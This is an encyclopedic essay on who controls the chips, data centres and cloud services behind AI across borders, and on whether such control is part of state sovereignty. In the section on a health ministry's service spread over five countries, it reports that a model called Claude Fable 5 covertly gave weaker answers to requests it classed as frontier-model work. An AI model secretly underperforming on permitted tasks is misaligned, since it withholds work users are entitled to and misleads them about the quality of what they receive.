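# Institutions for governing transnational AI compute and infrastructure

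## How AI computing crosses borders

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and a few companies own most of those chips. The chips pass through several countries before they are used, and the people who use a model often live in a different country from the machines that run it. Governments have therefore begun to ask who controls the computing that their hospitals and ministries rely on. Some proposals would keep control within each country, some would pool it among allies, and others would create international bodies to own, share out or inspect AI infrastructure.

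### Chips, data centres and cloud regions

The basic component is the accelerator, a chip that does many simple calculations at once. AI models consist largely of such calculations, so an accelerator runs them much faster than an ordinary processor. Leading examples are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, one accelerator draws about 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven, and Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022. Analysts use the H100 as a unit of computing capacity. A site with 100,000 "H100-equivalents" can do as much arithmetic as 100,000 H100s, whatever hardware it contains.

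For its database of sites, Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that run AI hardware and share either an owner of that hardware or an operator of the facility. A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 accelerators and uses more than 100 kilowatts. That is about ten times the power of a rack in an ordinary data centre, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains, and fans cannot carry off so much heat. Operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips instead, and large chillers outside the building release the heat. (The chillers show up in satellite images, which makes a big site hard to hide.)

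Several companies can share one site. At Abilene in Texas, Crusoe is building the campus, Oracle owns the data centre and OpenAI uses it.

Most customers rent computing over the network from a cloud company. They choose a cloud region, which is a group of data centres in one area, such as Frankfurt or Singapore. This choice determines where the machines are, but it does not change which company runs them, who owns the model on them, or which governments can give those companies orders.

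### Training a model and running it

A developer trains a model by passing huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 500 trillion trillion operations, which Epoch AI calculates would take a 2024 iPad around 400,000 years. Running the model, or inference, means loading the finished weights onto accelerators and computing an answer to each request.

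Training and running an AI model make different demands on a country. Training a frontier model takes roughly 100,000 closely connected accelerators, which need a great deal of power in one place. Running the model continues for as long as anyone uses it, and a company can spread that work over many smaller sites. Because the trained weights are a file, anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model in any country without the developer's help.

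The distance between a user and a data centre usually matters little. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York and perhaps 50 to reach Tokyo, while a model may take ten seconds to write a thousand words. Driverless cars and some games need quicker responses, but a ministry that wants a document summarised can use a data centre on another continent nearly as well as one nearby.

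### From chip design to the power supply

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI accelerators and send the designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which fabricates nearly all the world's AI chips. To print the circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. TSMC then joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, accounted for about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. It uses a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

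A buyer who loses one of these suppliers has almost no alternative. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, judged that chip production was limiting the growth of AI computing, since new factories take years to build. This scarcity also makes the supply chain attractive to governments that want leverage. Export controls require companies to get a licence from their government before shipping certain goods abroad. The United States has applied such controls to advanced AI chips for China since October 2022, and it and several allies also restrict the lithography machines and the memory.

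Once the chips exist, they need a site with electricity, and many countries fall behind at this stage. AI data centres in the United States alone may need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 per cent of American power generation, but half of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's. Speed matters even more than the price of electricity. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In the American case, a one-year delay cut that value of roughly $10 billion by about $543 million, while doubling electricity prices cut it by $441 million. They estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates (before any delay from the war in Iran) and 24 in the United States, with Germany the slowest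 of the ten. Much of the relevant data is proprietary, and they describe their conclusions as tentative.

The last link is the network. Fibre-optic cables, many of them under the sea, carry requests to the data centre and answers back.

### How much compute there is, and where

In the June paper, Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected the largest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, and companies and governments worldwide to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres. The American figure has since gone up. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the plans that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had announced by the end of October and got $720–740 billion in capital spending for the year. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. These totals cover everything the companies build,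 including Amazon's warehouses. Such growth may not last. Together with Oracle, the four companies spent $31.8 billion more in the latest quarter than they generated in cash from their operations, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. In a November survey, about half of fund managers expected at least one big company to announce a spending cut within six months.

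Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's AI capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a number that is already well out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Most of this capacity is in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American share of high-performance AI compute at around 75 per cent in 2025, and the European Union's at under 5 per cent. Newer estimates use customs records, which are a good source because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports from those records that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, a figure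 that includes chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports from the same research that the American share was 78 per cent for the first half of 2026.

China's share is the least certain of these figures. Epoch AI put it at 15 per cent in May 2025, based on a count of known clusters. It also estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle value would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

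A map of machines also doesn't show who uses them, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes about its own country figures. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies get about a fifth of their compute by renting machines in other countries, many of them in Southeast Asia. Ownership is distinct from both location and use. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Yet most developers of the leading models do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI notes about its ownership data.

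Public knowledge of individual sites is patchy too. Epoch AI's database describes 96 data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46 per cent of world capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent.

### Treaties, international organisations and jurisdiction

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law, but only on the states that consent to it. A treaty on data centres would not normally bind Amazon or TSMC directly, so each member would have to write the obligations into its own law and apply them to the companies under its jurisdiction.

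An international organisation is a body that states create by treaty. It has its own organs, typically an assembly of all members, a smaller council and a permanent staff, and legal personality, which lets it sign contracts and own property in its own name. One example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Such a body has the powers its members give it. It has no police, and its inspectors enter a country because that country has agreed to let them in.

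Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make rules for a person, thing or act, to judge cases under those rules, and to enforce the result. The power to make rules extends further across borders than the power to enforce them. A parliament may regulate what its country's companies do anywhere in the world, but its police may not enter a data centre abroad without the host state's permission. Governments often get round this by ordering the company's headquarters to act, since staff there can carry out the order remotely.

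### One service in five countries

Suppose the health ministry of country A wants doctors to be able to ask questions about patients' records. It buys access to a model owned by a company in B. That company runs the model in a data centre in C, on machines rented from an operator headquartered in D. Exporting the type of accelerator in those machines requires a licence from E. When a doctor in A types a question, the ministry's software encrypts it together with the patient's record and sends both to C. Servers there decrypt them, run the model and send back the answer.

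Each party may have any of four abilities. It can read the data if it can see the records, questions or answers. It can change the system if it can make the same question produce a different answer. It can switch the system off if it can end a service that is already running. It can refuse future supply if it can withhold the next chips, model version or contract while the existing service continues. A party has an ability if its own staff could exercise it, or if a company would obey an order to do so, whether or not the law allows it. These abilities correspond to fears that governments express, such as the leaks of intelligence, remote interference and loss of access to essential technologies mentioned in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

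| Party | Read the data | Change the system | Switch it off | Refuse future supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry in A | Yes | Only its own instructions and settings | Only for its own users | No, it is the buyer |
| Model's owner in B, or B's government through it | Yes, if the owner handles the requests | Yes | Yes | Yes, new versions and renewals |
| Government of C | Perhaps, by order or seizure | Hardly | Yes, through the building and its power | Yes, permits and power for expansion |
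| Operator from D, or D's government through it | Usually | In part, the machines and the software under the model | Yes | Yes, renewal of the lease |
| Government of E | No | No | No, once the chips are in place | Yes, new chips and replacements |

The operator can usually read the data because servers work on decrypted data and the operator's engineers administer the servers. Some newer accelerators encrypt their memory so that even those engineers can't read it. This reduces what the operator and the government of C can see, but the ministry has to trust the chip's maker.

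The model's owner has the widest reach. For example, on 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5. AI Central's *Grounded* recounts that the model gave deliberately weaker answers, without telling the user, whenever it classified a request as work on building frontier language models. Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document. After complaints, it apologised and made the switch to weaker answers visible, but kept the restriction. A health ministry would not have triggered this filter, but it would have had no easy way to detect a hidden filter that did affect it.

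Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The company took both models offline, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported, and it did so for every customer, Americans included, according to the law firm note Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, and by 9:59 that evening requests to the models returned errors. Access came back on 1 July, after the department lifted the controls, as Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported. In the terms of the example, the government of B switched off a service without going near the data centre in C or the chips from E. (Anthropic's older models kept running,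 so a customer could fall back on those.)

E can influence how existing chips are used by threatening to withhold future ones, even though it looks weakest in the table, with a single "yes". A US rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than a small cluster of about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk reports that existing providers have ninety days to obtain licences or face restrictions on later exports, and that a data centre that refuses to answer questions about its customers counts as a potential violator. It is uncertain whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. If E adopted a similar rule against A, the operator from D would have to choose between serving the health ministry and receiving its next shipment of chips. It might well drop the ministry even though its existing chips still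 worked.

The answers also depend on the arrangement. If the owner in B had published the model's weights and the ministry ran its own copy, B could no longer read, change or switch off anything, and could only withhold later versions.

Real cases seldom involve five separate countries. When a ministry rents an American model from an American cloud company, on chips that Washington licenses, the United States is B, D and E. The US government then has all four abilities, even if the data centre is next door to the ministry. China comes closest to filling every place itself, with its own models, operators and Huawei accelerators, but it has not eliminated its dependence on E. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

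## Whether control of infrastructure is part of sovereignty

If a foreign government can switch off a model that a health ministry uses, the ministry's country has a problem, but it is less clear whether the country has lost any sovereignty. It still makes its own laws, other states still recognise it, and it may only have chosen a bad supplier. The question is difficult partly because people use "sovereignty" to mean several different things.

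### Four senses of sovereignty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory, and authority as a right to command rather than the mere power to make people do things. Political scientists use the word "sovereignty" more broadly. Krasner's *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (2001) distinguishes four senses of it.

International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which lets a government sign treaties as their equal. Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's territory. Krasner renames it "Vattelian" in this article, after the jurist Emmerich de Vattel, because the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 had almost nothing to do with the idea. Domestic sovereignty is how a state organises authority at home and how well it can regulate what people there do. Interdependence sovereignty is the ability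 to control the movement of goods, money, people and information across the border. Recognition is a matter of right and border control a matter of capacity, while domestic sovereignty includes both.

A state can have some kinds of sovereignty without others. Zaire in the 1990s had international recognition but little effective government. Eastern European states were also recognized during the Cold War, but the Soviet Union interfered deeply in their domestic institutions. Members of the European Union used their legal sovereignty to give up some of their Westphalian sovereignty when they signed treaties that created a court and a monetary authority above them. Krasner calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together". A government worried about foreign compute should therefore say which kinds of sovereignty it expects to lose.

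### Power through infrastructure

Krasner's definitions don't explain how a state gets things done. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, defined infrastructural power as a state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions there. He contrasted it with despotic power, which is what rulers can do without negotiating with anyone. An ancient emperor could have someone nearby executed on a whim but had little control over people far away. A modern democratic government can't execute people on a whim, but it can tax wages at source, call up records on the whole population and enforce its will almost anywhere in the country within a day.

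Mann's feudal state is the closest historical parallel to a government that rents its computing. Medieval kings ruled largely through infrastructure that nobles, clergy and towns provided and controlled, and Mann ranked such states as the weakest of his four types. But he also concluded that hardly any technique of power belongs necessarily to the state, and that a state does not have to invent or monopolise the techniques it uses. Writing, for example, began in the temple storehouses of Mesopotamian city-states and later spread to traders and village priests, whose power came to rival that of the empires.

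The legal scholar Frank Pasquale thinks some of this power is now moving to companies. LPE Project's *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty* sets out his distinction between territorial sovereignty, which covers everything within a border, and functional sovereignty, which is a company's rule over one kind of activity, such as commerce or room rental. His main example is Amazon, which sets the terms on which others sell and settles disputes between buyers and sellers that might otherwise go to a small claims court.

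Francesca Musiani, who studies internet governance, proposed treating digital sovereignty as a set of practices built into infrastructure, meaning what officials, engineers and users do when they build, run and modify networks (Musiani, 2021, *Towards an Infrastructure-based Sociology of Digital Sovereignty Practices*). In her pilot case, Russia, the government passed laws to make the country's internet more autonomous, but the technical measures often caused collateral damage, and users invented ways around them. *Reassessing "infrastructuring digital sovereignty"* (Musiani, 2025) describes a European case, in which Gaia-X, a project for a European sovereign cloud, has struggled to get beyond the concept stage, and the French company Thales has fallen back on partnerships with Google and Microsoft.

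In both cases, the working system did not match the official account of sovereignty, and a scholar who read only the laws and strategies would have missed the difference. This is a good argument for Musiani's method, but it doesn't settle whether the working system is part of sovereignty or only something sovereignty needs.

### Two claims

The weaker claim is that control of infrastructure is a condition for exercising sovereignty rather than part of it. A state that governs through computing can use its authority only while the systems work as it directs. If they stop doing so, the state still has that authority, just as a judge locked out of the courthouse cannot hold a hearing but still holds office.

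The stronger claim is that control of infrastructure is part of sovereignty. On this view, a state that loses control of the systems it uses to govern has lost some sovereignty, even if nobody ever uses that control against it, just as it would if it lost control of a province.

The two claims give different answers when the supplier behaves well. Suppose a foreign company could switch off a country's tax system but never does. On the weaker claim the country is fully sovereign and runs a risk. On the stronger claim it is less than fully sovereign today. (Political philosophers have long argued over a similar case, the slave of a kind master, who does as he likes because the master never interferes. Philosophers in the republican tradition hold that he is unfree all the same.)

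A government that accepts only the weaker claim will weigh the cost of its own data centres against the likelihood and harm of a cut-off. One that accepts the stronger claim has a reason to pay for them even if a cut-off is very unlikely. Politicians seldom say which claim they mean. In *Digital sovereignty*, Pohle and Thiel (2020) sorted how governments and others use the term and found that most statements expressed aspirations rather than describing existing instruments.

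### Testing the argument

The case for the stronger claim runs as follows:

1. States make and carry out decisions through computing systems.
2. Whoever can read, change, stop or withhold those systems can defeat the decisions.
3. Authority that someone else can defeat is not final.
4. Sovereignty is final authority.
5. So a state is fully sovereign only if nobody else can do these things to its systems against its will, which is to say only if it controls them.

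Premises 3 and 4 are meant to show that control of infrastructure is part of what sovereignty means. Without them, the argument supports only the weaker claim that losing control can cause trouble for a sovereign state.

Premise 1 is true of nearly every state but not of every decision. A parliament can vote by raising hands, but a pensions office needs computers to pay a million people. AI differs from older government computing because officials also use it to prepare decisions. If they ask a model to rank the options, whoever controls the model can influence the choice. But officials who use a model to summarise documents could go back to reading them and still make the decision, though more slowly.

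The four abilities in premise 2, taken from the health ministry example, differ a good deal in which decisions they can defeat. Reading someone's data defeats a decision only if the decision needs secrecy, as a negotiating position or a military raid does. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was intercepting Brazilian traffic at cable landing points in the United States. Brazil's president protested at the United Nations in the name of sovereignty, but the interception itself had not stopped Brazil from doing anything. *Infrastructural power* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025) also describes Brazil's remedy, which was to speed up a direct cable to Europe with financial support from the European Union. Each of the cable's four fibre pairs has about 78 times the capacity of the old direct link.

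Withholding future chips or versions rarely blocks a government's decision immediately. Stopping a system blocks decisions that have a deadline and delays the rest. Changing a system is more dangerous, because the government may believe its decision has taken effect when it hasn't. The hidden filter in Claude Fable 5 was a mild example.

Being able to defeat a decision is also different from being able to make one. Mann made a similar point about armies, which can punish disobedience over a much wider area than they can govern. He wrote that Britain's expedition to the Falklands could beat Argentina but could not provide the islands with a political future. Similarly, a company that can stop a ministry's servers can block a health budget, but it can't draw one up unless officials have let its model do the drafting. So premise 2 holds for some abilities and some decisions, but the power it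 describes is a veto and falls short of a rival government's.

A different problem with premise 3 is that "final" can mean two things. Suppose a supreme court orders a prisoner's release and the jailer refuses. The ruling is final in law, because no higher court can overturn it, but not in practice, because the prisoner is still in the cell. If sovereignty means finality in law, premise 3 is false, since a foreign operator that stops a ministry's servers has not overruled the ministry. If sovereignty means finality in practice, premise 3 is true, but premise 4 then describes only effective control, which is one part of sovereignty.

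This second reading applies to only some of Krasner's four senses of sovereignty. It has no bearing on recognition, which a state keeps regardless of who runs its servers. It does apply to interdependence sovereignty, which consists only of control, and to the half of domestic sovereignty that concerns a government's ability to regulate behaviour.

It is less clear whether Westphalian sovereignty includes control of infrastructure. Krasner defines it as the exclusion of outside authority in law and in fact, and a supplier that merely ends a service to a ministry has not given it any orders. Standing conditions on how a service or product is used are closer to authority. Through its chip rule of November 2026, for example, the US government is in effect deciding whom data centres in other countries may serve.

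### Rights, suppliers and obedience

A lawyer might say that treating control of infrastructure as part of sovereignty confuses a capacity with a right. A burglar with a copied key can enter a house, but the house still belongs to its owner.

*Sovereignty in the Digital Era* (Pierucci, 2025) distinguishes de jure sovereignty, the formal authority that law recognises, from de facto sovereignty, the effective exercise of power. In the de jure sense, Zaire in the 1990s was exactly as sovereign as Sweden. That is reasonable when the subject is treaty-making, but it is of little help in judging whether a government can run its hospitals.

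An international court once faced a related question. In 1922 Austria promised not to violate its economic independence by granting any state a special regime or exclusive advantages that would threaten it. In 1931 it planned a customs union with Germany. *The customs union advisory opinion* reports that judges on both sides asked whether the plan would alienate or endanger Austria's independence. The court found the plan incompatible with the promise by eight votes to seven (Hansard 1931). The two governments had dropped the plan two days earlier. The wording of the promise fits the weaker claim, because it treats economic ties as a threat to independence rather than as a loss of it. Austria's duty came from an agreement it had signed, so the case gives no reason to think that a state without such an agreement breaks any rule by relying on its neighbour.

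A different worry about Pasquale's idea is that it makes "sovereign" too broad a term to be useful. He quotes the jurist Robert Lee Hale, for whom there is government whenever some people can tell others what to do and penalise those who refuse. By that test, a landlord is a government, and so is any firm that a state can't do without, from the grid operator to the maker of hospital ventilators.

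But the argument doesn't need this conclusion, because one party can lose sovereignty without another gaining it. General Motors, Mann wrote, ruled the assembly of cars and some aspects of its employees' lives, but not the territory around Detroit. He was willing to call great feudal lords "mini-states" because they also administered justice and raised troops. Amazon's dispute service makes it slightly more like those lords, but Amazon has no territory or army.

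Many vital suppliers don't reduce a state's sovereignty. Schramm (2026), in *Infrastructural Ordering*, reserves the term "infrastructure" for systems that several areas of life depend on, that users can't easily replace, and that can constrain what those users do. A large online shop doesn't meet this definition if its customers can go elsewhere. The supplier's location also matters, because a state can order its own electricity company to keep the power on, and take it over if it refuses, but has no such power over an operator abroad. The argument that control of infrastructure is part of sovereignty is therefore most plausible for foreign suppliers that can't readily be replaced.

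Even those suppliers have no claim to anyone's obedience. *Virtual sovereignty?*, an article on American internet platforms, concedes that the companies lack legitimacy but still describes their power as a virtual form of sovereignty. Schramm explains that they can manage without obedience because a person can refuse a command, while a drone that loses its connection stops responding. This explains why such power is effective, but it also seems to support the objection, because power that works without anyone's duty to obey is not authority in the philosopher's sense. The stronger claim, however, is about what the dependent state has lost, which doesn't depend on whether the company can be called sovereign.

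### The comparison with oil

States relied on foreign money, ships and oil long before they relied on foreign chips, and most of them remained states. It isn't obvious why relying on foreign computing should be different.

Greece and the Ottoman Empire both lost some autonomy to foreign lenders while keeping their recognition as states. In 1897 Greece lost a war with Turkey and could not pay its foreign debts. To get new loans, it accepted a commission with one member from each major power. The commission had absolute control over the revenues it chose, including the customs at Piraeus and the state monopolies on salt, matches and playing cards. One member of the Greek parliament argued that this suspended the country's independence. The Ottoman Empire, close to default in 1881, put some of its revenues under an administration that bondholders controlled, which had over eight thousand employees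 by 1912. Krasner counts such arrangements as breaches of autonomy. The two states lost autonomy because the lenders gained a say in how they ran their affairs. Borrowing abroad did not have this effect by itself, since Renaissance bankers charged kings high interest and put up with frequent defaults but left their governments alone.

Dependence on remote computing also differs from dependence on oil in practical ways, including how quickly a cutoff takes effect. An oil importer can keep months of supply in tanks, which gives it time to look for another seller. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, customers lost the model in under five hours.

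A supplier of computing can also cut off some uses and not others, whereas an oil seller can't decide which ministry burns the oil once it has been delivered. In autumn 2022, Ukrainian forces were preparing an attack on Russian positions in Crimea and were relying on Starlink, the satellite internet service that Elon Musk controls, to carry it out. They found they had no connection in some areas of the front, although the service still worked elsewhere. A cut-off like this prevents a state from carrying out its decision, rather than punishing the state for it as an embargo does.

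What happened over Crimea is still unclear. Musk later said that he had not switched anything off, only declined to activate the service there. Schramm considers this distinction secondary, since one man made the choice either way. But it matters for the stronger claim, because a supplier that declines to extend a service has not taken away a capacity that the state had. Ukraine would also have been less able to carry out its decisions without Starlink, so dependence can add to a state's power as well as make it vulnerable.

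Digital suppliers can be hard to replace, too. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of Claude. According to Schramm, the US military could not promptly replace the model and kept using it during that year's attacks on Iran. If the Pentagon can't change supplier quickly, a small country's health ministry probably can't either. The example is limited, though, because the Pentagon kept its access, so nobody stopped it from carrying out its decisions, and because OpenAI quickly offered itself as a substitute.

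Unlike a remote service, an accelerator keeps working for years after its exporter stops selling. A country with its own data centre and a copy of a model's weights is therefore in some respects safer than an oil importer, whose supplies are used up as it burns them. Speed, selectivity and poor replaceability are also matters of degree, so they mostly make the weaker claim more urgent. But selectivity gives the stronger claim some support, because a supplier that can choose which of a government's decisions take effect is doing a little of what rulers do.

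The comparison so far has been with countries that buy oil, but *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares buyers of "sovereign AI" with countries that had oil of their own. Companies such as Nvidia now sell governments data centres, clouds and models under that label, and the paper likens these companies to the British and American oil companies of the twentieth-century Middle East. It quotes a historian's remark that the only Iraqi thing about the Iraq Petroleum Company was the location of the oil. In Iran, a British company used complicated formulas to calculate the government's royalties, which helped it steer negotiations away from who should control the reserves.

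New contracts in the 1970s gave producing countries more ownership and control on paper. But the countries still had little ability to scrutinise the companies, so they might have had no more than "token authority", according to a study that Yew and colleagues quote. Training programmes had taught local workers to operate particular suppliers' machines, while the engineering and research stayed abroad. Yew and colleagues suspect that something similar is happening with AI. Nvidia trains developers in many countries to use its software, and the licence to run it in production starts at $4,500 per GPU per year.

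They admit that the parallel is imperfect. Oil companies came to extract a resource, whereas AI companies offer to supply one, and a government can build a data centre in places that have no oil. Much of their evidence about AI also comes from companies' marketing, which is better evidence of what sellers promise than of what contracts allow. The history does show that a state can own something valuable and have little control over it. Whether the buyers of sovereign AI are in that position depends on contracts that few outsiders have seen.

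### Owning the machines and being able to use them

A state could own every data centre, chip and cable on its territory without controlling how they are used. The chips might run only software that a foreign supplier has approved, and the supplier's government might keep a list of permitted uses that it can change at any time. If forecasting were not on the list, the machines would stop when a ministry tried to forecast the grain harvest, even though the state legally owned them.

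This state resembles Greece when it owned its salt monopoly but a foreign commission controlled the proceeds. An outside party makes rules for its government within its own borders, which Westphalian sovereignty excludes. The state would be somewhat better off if it had agreed to the list by treaty and could leave, though it would still need permission to forecast the harvest for as long as it stayed in. In Krasner's terms, it would then be using one kind of sovereignty to limit another, as the members of the European Union did.

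Now imagine a state that owns no machines at all. Its ministries run on data centres in three other countries. Treaties and contracts forbid anyone to read, change or stop its work without its consent, the operators follow its instructions, and the host countries' courts will enforce all this even against their own governments. (A digital embassy, in which one country hosts another's data or computing and leaves it some or all of the legal control, is a real arrangement of this type.)

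A tenant state can enforce its right to a service only if the host country's courts can keep that service running. Compensation two years later is little use to a ministry that cannot make payments tonight. The host government also has to obey its courts in a crisis, when it has most reason not to. Lenders to foreign states once had a similar problem. No court could make a state repay, and there was little collateral to seize, so lenders asked for control of the borrower's customs revenue. A careful tenant state would also want security, such as a working copy of its systems with a second host.

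If the rights are enforceable in this sense, the state that rents its machines governs itself better than the state that owns them all. Sovereignty therefore can't consist in owning infrastructure or in where it is located, although either may help to protect sovereignty. Unlike the owning state, the renting state has what one could call assured command, meaning that the systems carry out its decisions in time and nobody else can prevent it.

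Both cases are consistent with the weaker claim. The owner can't govern through machines that don't carry out its instructions, and the tenant can govern only while its rights hold. The stronger claim holds in a narrower form than its supporters usually give it. Assured command of the systems a government can't do without is part of domestic and interdependence sovereignty, to the extent that these consist of effective control. A government that can collect taxes only while a foreign company permits it has less control over taxation than one that needs no permission, even if the company never objects. Assured command is not part of international legal sovereignty. Westphalian sovereignty depends on whether an outsider makes rules for the state, which a foreign supplier may or may not do.

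A state's assured command can vary by system and by circumstance. A government may have it for its tax records but not for the model its doctors consult, and may keep it through a commercial dispute but lose it in a war.

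## Degrees of control over compute

Assured command is hard to measure because it depends on contracts, passwords and court rulings that outsiders rarely see. To compare countries' compute sovereignty, the degree to which a state controls the compute it relies on, researchers have used simpler measures, such as where the data centres are and which companies run them. A country can do well on one measure and badly on another.

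### Location, operator and chip vendor

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) asks three questions about each country: how much AI compute is on its territory, where the companies that own the data centres are from (meaning the cloud providers that operate them), and where the vendors of the accelerators inside are from. The paper doesn't say which question matters most, since that depends on what a government wants. A government that fears running short of compute may want data centres on its territory regardless of who owns them, and will accept the electricity, water and land they use.

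Separating legal from operational control helps a government work out what anyone can do with the machines, which it can't learn from any of the three answers. Legal control of a data centre is jurisdiction over it, while operational control is the practical ability to run it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes operational control as being able to observe the system, make decisions, validate them and act within local limits.

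A state can easily have legal authority over a data centre without technical control of it, or the reverse. A host government can send police to a foreign company's data centre, but the officers can't move a hospital's records to other machines without the passwords. An engineer at the company's headquarters abroad may be able to move them in minutes, despite having no legal authority in the host country.

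### The Oxford census

Hawkins and colleagues studied public clouds, which rent computing to any paying customer. They covered nine companies with about 70 per cent of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. They used the companies' websites to find out which accelerators a customer could rent in each cloud region.

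ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had accelerators. Those 132 were in 33 countries. Twenty-four of these countries had chips suited to training, and the other nine could only run finished models. Brazil was the only country in South America with accelerators, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

ITPro gives the count by territory, and The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives it by the operator's nationality:

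| | Regions with accelerators on its territory | Regions with accelerators run by its companies |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 27 | 6 (all European companies) |
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |

The EU hosts 27 regions, the most of any jurisdiction, but European companies run only six worldwide, far fewer than American or Chinese companies. Even if all six are in the EU, American and Chinese companies run at least 21 of the 27.

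If compute sovereignty requires both a data centre at home and a domestic operator, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have it. If it also requires a domestic chip vendor, the European countries no longer qualify, because only the United States and China have one, as Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* reports from the Oxford data.

The terms "Compute North" and "Compute South" come from an earlier census by the same researchers (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, 2024), which sorted countries by the best Nvidia chip that six providers offered there in October 2023. Besides the United States and China, fifteen countries had the A100 or the H100, which were good enough for training. These countries form the Compute North, and all but India are in the Global North. The thirteen countries in the Compute South had nothing better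 than the V100 of 2017, which is adequate for running models. Every other country is in the "Compute Desert", including all the poorer ones and several rich ones.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a state's place on this map affects what it can regulate. A Compute North country could require developers to have a model audited before they train it on local machines. A Compute South country could decide which finished models run locally but would have little influence on how developers make them. Their own interviews weaken the claim about Compute North countries. Cloud experts told them that developers could usually send training jobs to American cloud regions without much loss of performance, so a developer who disliked an audit could often train elsewhere.

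The interviews also suggested two reasons for the American lead. New chips may reach the United States first and spread later, in which case the gap should close. Or cloud companies may keep expanding where they already have large clusters, because scale makes them cheaper to run, in which case the lead will last. The number of countries equipped for training rose from 17 in the 2023 census to 24 in the later one, which fits the first explanation. But the later census covered three more companies, which may account for some of the rise.

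### What the public-cloud data leave out

The censuses show which kinds of chip a region offers but not how many. Cloud companies treat the quantities as highly confidential. The EU has one more region with accelerators than the United States but only a small fraction of its computing power. The experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought that American regions probably held more chips of any given type, so a proper count would widen the gap.

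The censuses of public clouds also leave out government supercomputers, small local clouds and the private clusters that companies such as Meta build for themselves. The 2023 census left out Google's TPUs as well.

Finland had one cloud region in 2023 with no GPUs on offer, which puts it in the Compute Desert, but it also hosted LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions, none with GPUs, and less than three years later it was among the quickest places in the world to build an AI data centre.

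The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* adopts the Oxford method, which is inexpensive and relies on public information, but warns governments not to treat the results as a definitive measure of success. The warning seems right, because although the method is good at showing when a country has no compute to rent, it is poor at comparing countries that have some.

### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

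In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for individual public and private projects instead of cloud regions. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", followed up the sources it found, and checked every entry by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. The wording of the question probably favoured projects already advertised as sovereign.

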